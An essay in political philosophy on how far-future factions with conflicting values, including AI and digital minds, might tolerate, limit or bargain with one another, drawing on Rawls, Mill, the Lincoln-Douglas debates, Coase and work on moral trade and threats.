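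Gray's approach has attractions for factions that expect to disagree for millions of years. In a Noema interview, he argued for bargains that people can renegotiate over time and that can vary from place to place, and against having courts fix the terms as rights. Gardels's *What Comes After Liberalism* describes Gray's more recent vision as a new Middle Ages of many jurisdictions. If founders can't foresee what their descendants will object to, they have good reason to let those descendants change the terms.

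The factions also have reason to worry about leaving basic rights unsettled. Rawls thought that keeping them open to bargaining raises the stakes of every political contest and makes people more insecure and hostile. Someone who refuses to settle such a question for good may be waiting until he is strong enough to get a better answer. Westphalia supports Rawls's view on this point, since the negotiators made peace more durable by settling what Augsburg had left in dispute.

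Ferrara has two further objections. First, Gray assumes that almost every way of life has something to gain from peace, but this doesn't explain why an agreement should bind very unequal parties, such as the United States and San Marino, equally. Gray ultimately has to rely on a rough balance of power to explain this. Second, Gray says that universal human values limit what a modus vivendi may include. People accept such limits because they think them right, whatever their interests, so Gray has brought back the moral principles he wanted to do without. Ferrara compares him to a pacifist who allows wars of self-defence and so becomes a just war theorist.

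Both objections are harder to answer for a settlement than for a country. The factions may differ in size by far more than any two states do. Some may not be human and might not recognise universal human values as theirs. Gray's assumption about peace also does not hold for any faction that would prefer a lifeless universe to its present situation. Ferrara still thinks truces are useful within a broadly Rawlsian theory, because they can let liberal and non-liberal groups live together without oppression. A settlement might similarly rest on shared principles among most of its members and on a truce with the rest.

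In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, Basu (2021) defends truces while keeping Rawls's definitions. She argues that self-interest alone can keep people loyal to a democracy even as power changes hands. A party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to do better in the long run by following the rules than by overthrowing them. The winners leave office when their term ends because too many citizens would resist them if they stayed.

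This works only under conditions that Basu takes from the political scientists Mittal and Weingast. The rules must limit what the government can do, and everyone must expect to be better off with the agreement than without it. Citizens must be willing to defend the agreement even when the victim of a violation is somebody else, and must expect one another to do the same. A citizen who ignores an attack on her neighbour's rights must expect him to ignore an attack on hers. Far-sighted self-interest can then produce much of the cooperative behaviour that Rawls thought required moral principles.

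Basu's case depends on rejecting Rawls's comparison with a treaty. A democratic constitution creates the offices that people compete for, so everyone knows beforehand that power will change hands and within what limits. A treaty doesn't govern how states gain and lose power, and it sets up no government over them. Factions with separate domains and armies are more like states. Basu's argument would help them if they first created common institutions that could punish an attacker.

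The parties to Westphalia went some way towards this. The Library of Congress notes that they promised to defend every article of the peace against anyone, whatever his religion. Factions that object to one another may find such a promise hard to keep. If a powerful neighbour attacks the herders, the miners should help, because they could be attacked next. But the miners have always wanted the sheds closed, and the attacker may close them. They will help only if they fear for the mine more than they hate the sheds, or if they have a principle that requires it.

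### Which whole-world doctrines could join a consensus

A faction with whole-world values can join an overlapping consensus if its own doctrine gives it a reason for restraint that would still apply if it gained power. Many Christians have claimed to have such a reason, because they hold that nobody can believe unwillingly and that only sincere faith pleases God.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Augustine defended that argument against coercion in his early writings but changed his mind when the Donatists threatened to split the African church. He came to think that force could be a duty of love if nothing else would save someone's soul. He pointed to people who had returned to the Catholic church under pressure and now believed sincerely. If the only argument against coercion is that it doesn't produce real belief, a faction with better methods of persuasion may stop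 finding that argument convincing.

In 1686 the French philosopher Pierre Bayle gave toleration a firmer basis. He argued that people of any faith or none can recognise basic duties of respect and reciprocity, and that religious truths cannot override these duties because such truths rest on faith. He knew Augustine's arguments and did not rely mainly on the claim that nobody can force belief. A believer who accepts his argument can be certain that she is right and still see why her certainty doesn't entitle her to rule anyone else. She could join a consensus, and gaining power would not give her a reason to leave it.

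Utilitarians are a harder case. Rawls doubted that they could be relied on to protect everyone's liberties, because suppressing some people's liberties might turn out to be the best way to increase total welfare. He hoped that they might support those liberties indirectly, as the best means to welfare in the long run. Whether that support would last depends largely on why they expect this. Utilitarians who respect borders because they distrust their own predictions might stop once they had 90% of the world and an excellent record of forecasting. They would pass Rawls's test more safely if they also valued fairness for its own sake, though many would say they were then no longer utilitarians.

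Someone who wants no suffering anywhere can join the consensus if it excludes the worst cruelty and she also accepts a principle against ruling other people by force. Her difficulty is to tolerate some of the things she objects to. If she thinks any suffering justifies intervention, she can tolerate none of them, and can offer her neighbours a truce at most.

A faith that commands its members to suppress heresy wherever they can is in the same position as both churches in the sixteenth century. So is a paperclip maximiser, for a different reason. It may keep its agreements perfectly as long as that produces more paperclips, but if its goals don't include fairness, it has no moral grounds for accepting anything.

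Rawls described how a truce among factions might turn into a consensus over several generations. Most people have never worked out exactly how their religion or philosophy bears on politics. They can come to value fair institutions for what those institutions achieve, and if they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. Trust grows as people see others keeping to the rules. Rawls suggested that it is difficult, if not impossible, to keep believing that people are damned after long cooperating with them on fair terms.

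Separate domains could slow this process down. Catholics and Protestants who share a city have to trade, serve on councils and bury their dead near one another. Distance would keep quarrels between factions in different galaxies from turning violent, but these factions might have no dealings at all, and so would have little chance to become friends or learn that people they consider heretics are decent.

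The process also depends on people's doctrines being loose enough to change. An AI with a simple, precise goal, like the one in Christiano's example, may never revise that goal. Centuries of fair dealing would help it predict how its neighbours behave but would not change its reasons for cooperating with them.

A settlement could probably include some intolerant factions. Rawls argued that intolerant minorities do little harm while they are small and likely to stay small, and persistent shares would help keep them small. An intolerant faction that starts with 5% of the world would still have about 5% after a million years. The other factions would need to keep supporting toleration for its own sake and avoid allying with the intolerant faction against one of their own.

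## Wrongs done inside another faction's domain

An intolerant faction with 5% of the world may be harmless to its neighbours and still be dreadful for the people who live under it. Suppose it keeps slaves but never crosses a border, honours its treaties, and never increases its share. The other factions may have good reasons to leave domains alone and still think that slavery outweighs those reasons. Forst would place this objection in the rejection component of toleration. If the other factions are right, a settlement has to limit what a faction may do at home, and somebody has to decide where the limits lie.

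### Disapproving of a practice and speaking for its victim

Liberals often start from the harm principle. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. If an action would be bad for the person himself, that is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

Being offended doesn't count as being harmed. Mill compares a bigot who feels injured by worship he thinks wrong to a thief who wants someone's purse. The bigot's feeling doesn't deserve the same weight as the worshippers' attachment to their faith, just as the thief's desire doesn't deserve the same weight as the owner's desire to keep the purse. Mill's examples are bans that would restrict his Protestant readers. Pork sincerely revolts the majority in a Muslim country, and most Spaniards of his day considered any non-Catholic worship grossly impious.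 If strong feelings could justify a ban, Protestants could object to these bans only by saying that they were right and the others wrong, which is how persecutors argue.

Mill also saw how easily people can describe their disapproval as an injury. A temperance society claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded its members' "social rights", because it created disorder and surrounded them with moral danger. Mill thought this amounted to claiming a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, and that such a right would leave no one any freedom. A faction with whole-world values could make the same claim against any neighbour it disliked.

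The miners' objection to the herders' sheds could be a complaint of either kind. We gave it a value of −3, but that number doesn't record the reason. If the thought of the sheds makes the miners miserable, the complaint is about their own suffering, and Mill would tell them to put up with it. If they object because the animals are in pain, they are complaining on the animals' behalf. Keeping all news of the sheds out of the miners' domain would resolve the first complaint but not the second.

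Mill's principle needs care when we apply it to factions, because it makes each individual sovereign over his own body and mind, and a faction's domain contains many people. What outsiders regard as a faction's own business may be one member's treatment of another. Mill faced this problem with the Mormons, who practised polygamy in a remote desert after mobs drove them from their earlier home. He thought polygamy deepened women's subjection and directly violated the principle of liberty, but he opposed sending an army. He argued that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women entered any others, given that custom taught them to think marriage was the one thing they needed. He thought objectors could send missionaries but should otherwise leave the Mormons alone, as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied people leave, and the sufferers did not ask outsiders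 for help.

Mill also excluded children from his principle and, more troublingly, whole peoples he considered barbarous. He thought despotism over them was legitimate if it improved them. A faction sure of its superiority could use that exception to justify ruling almost anyone.

### Letting each territory decide

Americans argued about a settlement of this kind in the 1850s. In 1820 Congress had permanently banned slavery in the land bought from France north of a set line, except in Missouri. In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois replaced that ban with "popular sovereignty", which let the settlers of Kansas and Nebraska decide for themselves. Abraham Lincoln returned to politics to oppose him, and in 1858 the two held seven debates while competing for Douglas's Senate seat.

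In his *Seventh Joint Debate* with Lincoln, at Alton, Illinois (1858), Douglas said that there would be peace throughout the Union if each state minded its own business and did not meddle with its neighbours. Elsewhere, in a passage reproduced by House Divided, a Civil War archive, he went further than Mill and said that the Union did not allow states even to complain of one another's policies.

Douglas's best argument was about power. By his count, twelve of the thirteen original states held slaves when the founders wrote the Constitution. If they had insisted on one rule for everybody, the slave states would have won the vote and imposed slavery on the whole country. He said the free states had become a majority because each state could choose, and he asked whether they would now abandon that principle merely because they had the votes. Rawls expected parties to a truce to abandon its terms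 in this way once they had the power to do so.

Douglas applied his principle of popular sovereignty even when it hurt the slaveholders. He fought a proslavery constitution for Kansas because a minority had drawn it up in the majority's name, and the settlers then rejected it by nearly ten to one. According to the Claremont Review of Books, the scholars Burt and Jaffa defend him by arguing that his silence about morality was a strategy, since he expected popular sovereignty to produce free states and could not say so without provoking the South.

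Lincoln had given his main answer four years earlier, in his *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise* (1854). He agreed that communities should govern themselves, and said he would not trouble himself about Virginia's oyster laws or Indiana's cranberry laws. But he argued that whether self-government covered slavery depended on whether a Black man was a man. If he was, a white man who governed him without his consent was a despot, and the principle of self-government, which Douglas was using to permit slavery, forbade it. Southerners argued that since nobody objected to a settler taking his hog to Nebraska, nobody should object to him taking his slave. Lincoln called this perfectly logical if there was no difference between hogs and slaves.

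He also asked why the territory should be the unit that decides. If the people most closely concerned should decide, then each settler should decide for himself whether to own slaves. By that reasoning, thirty-one citizens of Nebraska had no more right to stop a thirty-second from holding slaves than thirty-one states had to keep slavery out of a thirty-second state. The decision passes from the nation to the territory and then to the slaveholder, but never to the person he owns.

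Douglas's neutrality therefore depended on a view about who counted. In the third debate, at Jonesboro, he told the crowd that no Black person should ever be a citizen, and that he did not believe God had made Black people capable of self-government. Later, at Alton, he said that the signers of the Declaration of Independence meant only white men when they declared all men equal. He denied that Black people must therefore be slaves, but he left each state to decide what rights they had. Anyone who thought Black people counted could not have regarded a vote among white settlers as letting the people concerned decide.

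Lincoln's best-known argument at Alton is weaker than the one about despotism. He said that anyone who thinks slavery wrong cannot say that a community has a right to it, because people have no right to do wrong. Taken literally, this would rule out tolerating anything one thinks wrong. The better test is whether a practice wrongs somebody who hasn't agreed to it, so a faction can consistently let its neighbours worship a false god while denying that they have a right to own one another.

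Lincoln's practical aims were limited. He insisted that slavery must not enter new land, but he disclaimed any power to disturb it in the states that already had it. In 1854 he admitted that even with all earthly power he would not know what to do about slavery there, and that his own feelings would not allow him to make freed slaves the political and social equals of white people. He also wanted the territories as homes for white settlers, an objection to slavery's spread made on their behalf rather than the slaves'.

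That restriction fits a settlement about the distant future well. When the factions sign it, nearly all the resources it covers may lie in galaxies that nobody has reached, so a ban on slavery there would take nothing from anyone's present domain. Lincoln also argued for imposing such a ban early, because the first few settlers can bring slavery in and the many who follow can't easily remove it. Douglas regarded the restriction as indirect interference. He said that Lincoln would surround the slave states with free ones until the land could no longer feed the growing number of slaves. A faction that needs new territory to continue its way of life could make a similar complaint.

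### Sandel's objection and Rawls's reply

The dispute bears on Rawls's hope that people can agree on political principles without settling their deeper disagreements. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, compares that hope with Douglas's policy and asks why the value of cooperation should always outweigh the religious and philosophical convictions that Rawls wants citizens to set aside. It would if all those convictions were false, but Rawls refuses to say they are. Sandel concludes that, on grave moral questions, whether we can reasonably set a doctrine aside depends partly on whether it is true.

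He argues that this leaves Rawls with too little to say against Douglas. A follower of Kant can condemn slavery because it fails to treat persons as ends in themselves, and many abolitionists condemned it on religious grounds, but political liberalism can't rest on either argument. It could appeal to the ideas of equal citizenship in American political culture. That appeal works today, after the Civil War and the civil rights movement, but in 1858 the Constitution still counted three fifths of the slaves in allotting seats in Congress and required the return of runaways, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans were not citizens.

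Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, replied that this was a misunderstanding. He argued that equal basic liberties are essential to any reasonable political conception of justice and that slavery plainly violates them, so Lincoln's view was reasonable and Douglas's was not. In a note he added that a political conception is a moral idea, not whatever a people has established, and that the prevalence of slavery in 1858 did not support slavery. He also thought the abolitionists could have given political reasons alongside their religious ones.

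This answers the charge that Rawls can only repeat what his own society already believes. But it assumes that enslaved people are among those who should have equal liberties, which Douglas denied. Rawls can defend this assumption. He thinks of citizens as having two "moral powers," the ability to understand and act on principles of justice and the ability to form their own idea of a good life, and enslaved adults obviously had both.

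The slaveholders' conduct suggests that many of them knew slavery was wrong. Lincoln reminded Southerners that in 1820 they had voted almost unanimously to make the African slave trade punishable by death, though nobody had thought of hanging a man for catching wild horses. He also said they would not shake hands with a slave dealer. The country had 433,643 free Black people, who would have sold for over $200 million as slaves at the prices of the time, and Lincoln argued that only a sense of justice could have led owners to give up so much property.

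### When people disagree about who can be wronged

Rawls's reply works less well when the dispute is about a being that lacks, or may lack, those two powers, as in Sandel's other example, abortion. If the Catholic Church is right that a human life in the full moral sense begins at conception, letting each woman decide permits about 1.5 million killings a year (the American figure Sandel used), and defenders of that policy would need the kind of justification people offer for a war. Sandel thinks a right to abortion is defensible, but he says its defenders must show that an early fetus differs morally from a child, and that they cannot avoid the question by appealing to toleration.

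Rawls would have citizens vote on abortion. Each should support whatever balance of political values she sincerely thinks most reasonable, and the result is legitimate law even if it is mistaken. Catholics who lose may go on arguing and need not have abortions themselves, but they may not resist by force. Rawls had seemed to defend abortion in the first three months in an earlier footnote, but he later explained that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument.

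A fair vote gives the losers a reason to keep the peace, but it can't show them that nobody is being killed. It also requires a common legislature, which factions in separate domains may not have. If each domain votes by itself, the factions have returned to popular sovereignty.

Animals are in an even weaker position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls tests principles of justice by asking what trustees would choose on behalf of the members of a society, without knowing anything particular about the people they represent. Each trustee tries to secure rights, opportunities and wealth for his own client, and is indifferent to how the others do. Hens have no trustee. Citizens could still vote for more humane sheds, but the hens would then depend on someone caring about them, and perhaps nobody in the herders' domain does.

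Carlsmith defends broad freedom in one's own backyard but does not extend it to torture. Parents may not torture their children even in the privacy of their own living room, and he thinks some human rights abuses justify crossing a national border. He expects similar problems once people can create suffering minds on their computers at home. Owning the computer will not entitle them to abuse those minds, just as owning a house does not entitle them to abuse a child.

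Carlsmith can hold this view and still leave the paperclip-makers alone, because the interference he supports often defends someone else's boundaries. A child's body belongs to the child, so a parent who tortures the child is the one who violates a boundary. Carlsmith finds the same attitude in "Three Worlds Collide", Yudkowsky's story about aliens who eat their own children. The humans who meet them decide to intervene by force, but they also look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture. They can stop this particular wrong without remaking the aliens' world to suit themselves.

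In the story we know that the children are conscious. A settlement's members might not know this about one another's creations, or might not agree that it matters. Carlsmith doubts that our present concept of consciousness can support the moral importance people give it. Aliens with a slightly different concept might examine us and conclude that we lacked what matters morally. He tentatively suggests looking at how much agency and intelligence a being has, and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. He admits that this needs much more work, and recommends caution and inclusiveness in the meantime.

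The following table applies four possible tests to five kinds of being. The answers are rough, and the last two beings are imaginary.

| Test | Enslaved adult | Newborn child | Hen | Simple simulated mind in pain | Sophisticated AI that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it suffer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it have Rawls's two moral powers? | Yes | Not yet | No | No | Perhaps |
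| Is it human? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it have agency and intelligence? | Yes | Not yet | A little | Very little | Yes |

An enslaved adult passes every test of moral standing, so people who disagree deeply about those tests can still agree about slavery. None of the other examples passes them all. Every faction could sign a rule against harming others and mean something different by "others", and the rule would settle only the cases they already agreed on.

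Some factions would add beings that the table leaves out. A faith may hold, for example, that false worship wrongs God. Defenders of laws against Sunday amusements used a version of this argument, and Mill replied with a Latin maxim meaning that the gods can look after injuries to the gods. He wanted proof that the offence also wronged a fellow creature. That is a sensible rule for people of many religions who have to live together, but it removes God from the list of possible victims, so a believer may reasonably say that Mill has taken a side.

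The problem remains even when a faction is unsure whether a being has moral standing. Suppose that, in the earlier model, two factions have half the world each, and one fills its half with simulated workers. The other thinks there is only a 10% chance that these workers can suffer. It values each unit of resources used this way at −20 if they can and zero if they can't, for an average of −2. Its own half is worth 0.5 to it and its neighbour's half −1, so its expected total is −0.5, which by its own values is worse than a lifeless universe. Although both factions can sincerely believe in the harm principle, the neighbour is certain that the workers have no experiences and regards any demand to inspect them as pure meddling.

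### The right to leave

One way to avoid this argument is to let the people affected judge for themselves. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as a collection of communities that tolerate one another. They may live by illiberal rules, and no central authority is entitled to make them liberal, but their members must be free to leave. The factions wouldn't have to agree on a list of wrongs. This standard rules out slavery because slaves can't leave. It permits a monastery's harsh discipline because a monk who finds it unbearable can go, and one who stays has presumably found something there worth the hardship.

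A right to leave does little for people who have nowhere to go. At Alton, Lincoln asked how many Democrats in the neighbourhood had moved to Illinois from slave states to get away from slavery, and someone called out a thousand and one. Lincoln asked where they would have gone if Illinois had already allowed slavery when they came.

Neighbouring factions must also be willing to let the person stay. The American Constitution obliged free states to hand back runaway slaves, a duty that Lincoln called a "dirty, disagreeable job". If a faction counted its digital workers as equipment, a settlement that strictly protected each faction's title to everything in its domain could likewise oblige the others to return escaped workers as stolen property. The right to leave therefore doesn't avoid the question of standing, because the other factions have to decide whether an escaped worker is a refugee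 or property.

Children can't use the right to leave when they most need it. Mill said that others must protect them from their own actions and from outside injury, but in a closed domain the only adults available may be the ones hurting them. By the time they are old enough to go, they may have learned to see leaving as unthinkable or damnable. Mill's explanation of why women accepted polygamy shows how far upbringing can shape what people agree to.

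The makers of digital minds would have far more control over them than any parent has over a child. They could design a worker to dread the outside world or to run only on their own hardware, or they could delete it at the end of each day. Mill's condition that the sufferers have not asked for help would then be easy to meet, because a mind with neither the wish nor the means to ask will stay silent, as hens do.

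A mind that wants to leave its faction, and can, still needs resources to live on. If it arrives with nothing, the faction that takes it in has to support it from its own share. If it takes part of its old faction's share with it, leaving becomes a real option, but shares are no longer fixed. If the resources come from a common fund instead, a faction could gain by creating minds that will emigrate.

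### A short list of rights

A list of basic rights can protect people who cannot leave. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal societies should tolerate some societies that are not liberal. Such a society may have an official religion and deny its members an equal vote, but it must be peaceful, consult its members in some way, and respect a short list of human rights, which includes security of life, freedom from slavery and a measure of liberty of conscience. Societies that violate these rights may face outside pressure and, in grave cases, intervention.

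Under a list like this, the monks wouldn't have to hold elections, and nobody could keep slaves. The list is short, which makes it easier to accept, but it leaves many objections unaddressed. It doesn't help the opponent of slaughterhouses or Yudkowsky's alien children, because the rights are human rights. The factions could rewrite them as the rights of all beings who can suffer, or of all who can reason, but they would have to choose between the two, and some factions would refuse to sign either version.

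Founders might prefer to use a general word and leave its application to their descendants. Lincoln read the American founding documents this way. He pointed out that the Constitution refers to slaves only as "persons", and he believed the framers chose that word so that nothing in the text would recall slavery once it was gone. He thought the Declaration set a standard of equality for later generations to approach, even if they never fully reached it.

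A settlement that protected "persons" could likewise come to cover minds that nobody had imagined when the factions signed it. But the herders may have signed on the understanding that a hen is not a person. If the word later comes to include hens, they will say their neighbours have changed the terms. Herders who foresee this may refuse to sign a settlement with such an open term.

### Intervention by a majority

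A right to leave and a list of rights both depend on someone able to enforce them against an unwilling faction. The factions could instead let a majority decide which practices to stop. This arrangement is the most flexible, because a majority can respond to cruelties that no founder foresaw, but it is also the most dangerous for small factions.

Mill feared the tyranny of the majority, but he trusted majorities more on questions of duty to others than on private conduct. He reasoned that on the former, people only have to judge their own interests, by considering how a practice would affect them. That reasoning fails when the victims have no vote and don't resemble the voters. Voters in the twelve slaveholding states in Douglas's example might have judged their own interests quite accurately and still supported slavery.

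Whether other factions can stop a wrong also depends on how many factions commit it. Christiano accepts that strategy-stealing, even if it works, doesn't protect a small faction from a large coalition. Suppose there are ten equal factions. If one keeps slaves, the other nine can stop it. If six keep slaves, the other four can't stop them, and the six may be able to force the four to return runaways.

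So the settlement will protect victims only if enough powerful factions care about them. And when those factions do step in, they give up pure share-preservation, which promised each faction that it would keep its share whatever it valued and could use its domain as it liked. A ban on slavery withdraws the second promise even if the slaveholders keep every acre. If they fight back, the coalition may have to take their resources as well, and the first promise goes too. (The others might pay them to stop, but that would treat the slaves' freedom as something their owners were entitled to sell.)

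Few people would regret breaking those promises to slaveholders. But as long as the settlement lasts, the coalition has to remain strong enough to break them, and the same strength would let it suppress a harmless sect. The factions could guard against this by requiring three quarters of them to approve any intervention, but then three slaveholding factions out of ten could block an intervention.

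## Bargaining over the whole outcome instead of dividing resources

Factions could bargain over everything that happens in every domain, and their starting shares would then matter mainly as something to bargain with. Christiano expected something like this when he wrote that powerful agents would probably decide together what to do with the universe. Three slaveholding factions that can block an intervention may still be willing to give up slavery in exchange for something else they want. A faction whose practice wrongs nobody but appals its neighbours may be willing to make a similar trade.

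### Five units each

Suppose factions A and B hold five units of resources each, and each unit is worth 1 to its owner. B also has a practice that is worth 1 to B and −10 to A. A is indifferent to everything else B does, and B doesn't care what happens in A's domain.

If each leaves the other alone, A gets 5 − 10 = −5 and B gets 5 + 1 = 6. If B instead drops the practice in return for two of A's units, A gets 3 and B gets 7, so both gain. But A's share of the world falls from 50% to 30% because A cares about what happens in B's domain.

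Two units is fairly favorable to A. B will accept anything above one unit, and A would rather give up all five than let the practice continue, since that would leave it at 0 instead of −5. A standard formula in bargaining theory, devised by the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here it would have A give B 5.5 units. A has only five, so it would hand over all of them and still consider itself better off.

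B's descendants may later take up another practice of the same kind. A second deal on the same terms would leave A with one unit, too little for a third. A can't copy B's method, because nothing A does at home bothers B. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here purely because the two factions' values differ. If many bargains went like this one, the world would gradually pass to the factions that cared least about what happened outside their own territory.

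### Who has to pay whom

B can say that it took nothing from A, because A offered two units for a change in B's domain and got something A valued at ten. A can reply that it gave B those two units to stop doing what B should never have done.

Economists have had a similar argument about pollution. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) explains that the English economist A. C. Pigou implicitly gave the injured party a right to be free of the harm. Ronald Coase thought it was often unclear who had the right, and described such cases as conflicts between two parties over how to use one resource. Allowing a paper mill to discharge its waste harms its neighbours, but forbidding it harms the mill.

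Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the most productive arrangement whoever held the right to begin with. In one of his examples, a cattle-raiser's herd damages a neighbour's crops. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, that $3 is part of the cost of keeping it whether or not the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, because he must either pay the farmer $3 or forgo the $3 that the farmer would pay him not to keep it.

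In the five-unit example, if B has a right to the practice, A pays B to stop. If A has a right that nobody engage in it, B must buy A's permission. B would pay at most 1 and A wouldn't accept less than 10, so B stops. The practice ends under both rules, as Coase would expect, but under the second rule A and B each keep their share of 5.

This result depends on A having enough to offer. If the practice were worth 6 to B, A would be willing to give B six units to end it but has only five. The practice would then continue if B had the right to it and stop if A had the right to forbid it. The first assignment of rights may therefore permanently decide an issue that a small faction cares about intensely.

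So whether the bargain is fair depends on who was entitled to what before it began, which bargaining can't settle. If the practice is a form of worship that A finds revolting, most liberals would say that B has a right to it. If so, A paying B to stop is no more unfair than A buying a field. If the practice is torture, paying B to stop treats the victims' safety as B's property, which is also the objection to paying slaveholders. The calculation also leaves out the victims' suffering, because the −10 measures only how much A minds. If A minded the torture only half as much as losing one unit, it would offer too little and the torture would continue, however bad it was for the victims.

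### Trade between moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) names this kind of bargain and defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that meat production causes. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to the poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the arrangement makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

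Opponents can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both admire. The deal can work even if each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two gifts together would do only as much good as $500 for their own side, and prefers the deal as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Two faiths that spend heavily on converting each other's members could similarly agree to spend the money on hospitals instead.

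Ord also considers choices that don't divide neatly. Two people might get more done if they worked on the same project, but each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. They could flip a coin to decide which project to work on together. This could help the sect that needs 30% of the world's resources for its temple. Two such sects with 15% each can't build their temples separately, but if they pool their resources and draw lots, each has an even chance of getting its temple. So even factions with parochial values can do better by bargaining than by keeping to their shares.

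Some factions' principles would limit what they could trade. A faith that forbids supporting idolatry couldn't pay idolaters with resources the idolaters would spend on more idols. Outsiders may also lose from a deal. Suppose a third faction doesn't mind B's practice but dislikes everything else B does, at −1 for each unit B holds. If A pays B two units, the third faction loses 2. Ord accepts that moral trade can make the world worse in the eyes of people who took no part in it, though he expects many of them to gain.

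Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul is avoiding meat, which Ord calls factual trust. She could check on him, or each could deposit money that they would lose by cheating. She also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Neither inspections nor contracts can provide this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done.

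Moral trade is rare so far. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped people in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were lawful if they were honest and no money changed hands. Before the 2012 election, another site offered to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before completing any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. These cases show that strangers will sometimes bargain over political aims, but they involved only single votes and modest donations, which are much smaller concessions than a faction giving up part of its way of life.

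### How much trade can add

*Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, is more hopeful about the distant future. Factions may want different kinds of star system or different locations. Some will be more patient than others, or more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. A minority that cares about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, if the others had to give up little to do so. Superintelligent advisers could find bargains that people would miss and write contracts that nobody could break. The parties could then trust each other to keep a deal, but they would still have to work out what each would have done without one.

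Some trades involve what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", a use of resources that serves two sets of values at once. In an example from its work on moral public goods, the owner of one galaxy cares about pleasure and the owner of another cares about freedom. Forethought suggests that the first could make her society much freer while giving up little pleasure, and the second could make his much more pleasant while giving up little freedom. Each would then get something they valued from both galaxies.

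The gains from bargaining over the whole outcome are limited when values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Suppose two factions with such values each hold half the world and consider each other's favourite projects worthless. If each spends its half on its own favourite project, it gets 0.5 of the value it would get from the whole world. If they instead devote the whole world to a hybrid good that is, per unit of resources, a fraction *h* as valuable to each faction as its favourite project, each gets *h*. Both gain only if *h* is above 0.5, and even a perfect hybrid, with *h* equal to 1, would only double what each gets.

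A hundred equal factions could each gain up to a hundredfold, but the hybrid would have to be nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and Forethought doubts that such a hybrid usually exists. The more specific each faction's goals are, the less likely any compromise is to come close to satisfying them all. A faction that wants one precise kind of bliss and another that wants one precise kind of wisdom might both do better alone.

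This pessimism applies to neighbours who consider one another's projects worthless but not bad. The values of A and B are also linear in resources, yet their deal takes A from −5 to 3, because it removes something A considers bad and B hardly needs. Factions that detest a minor part of their neighbours' lives may therefore have more to gain from trade than factions that are indifferent to one another. They gain nothing if the detested practice is the neighbour's main purpose, because they can't offer enough for the neighbour to give it up.

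The timing of a bargain also matters. People who mostly want things that soon satisfy them, such as a home and a comfortable life, might settle for little today, but Forethought points out that they will be harder to satisfy once they are very rich and already have those things. It also thinks that giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views could achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of many of them. That would be a good bargain for the rest of the world, even if the people who hold those views had little power to demand it.

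### From trade to threats

Offering to pay people to give up a practice gives others a reason to take it up. Ord imagines someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this can't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. His argument is less reassuring when the people who would be paid act first.

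Suppose B has no interest in its practice, a kind of cruelty that would use up one of B's five units and is still worth −10 to A. B announces that it will carry out the practice unless A hands over two units. This is a threat as defined in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), because B says it will do something harmful that it would otherwise have no interest in doing. The table compares this threat with the original trade, giving A's total first.

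| | B enjoys the practice | B has no use for the practice |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to pay | −5 and 6 | −5 and 4 |
| A pays two units | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| B never learns that A objects | −5 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

Once A has given B what it wants, you can't tell from the result alone whether B offered a trade or made a threat. A trade leaves A better off because B was willing to deal, while a threat leaves A worse off than if B had never heard of A's concerns. The difference lies in what B would have done anyway, which Ord thinks is the hardest thing to establish. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, likewise finds it difficult to distinguish threats from trades that benefit both sides.

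A threat can affect a bargain without anyone carrying it out. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that the result of any bargain depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and that clever bargainers may choose this fallback strategically. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes Nash's 1953 model, in which each side picks what it will do if there is no agreement, knowing that the bargain will start from there. If B's fallback is to live as usual, Nash's formula leaves A and B with five units each. If B's fallback is the cruelty, A gives B 4.5 of its units, which leaves B with 95% of the world. A has no similar fallback, short of attacking B, because B is indifferent to everything A could do at home.

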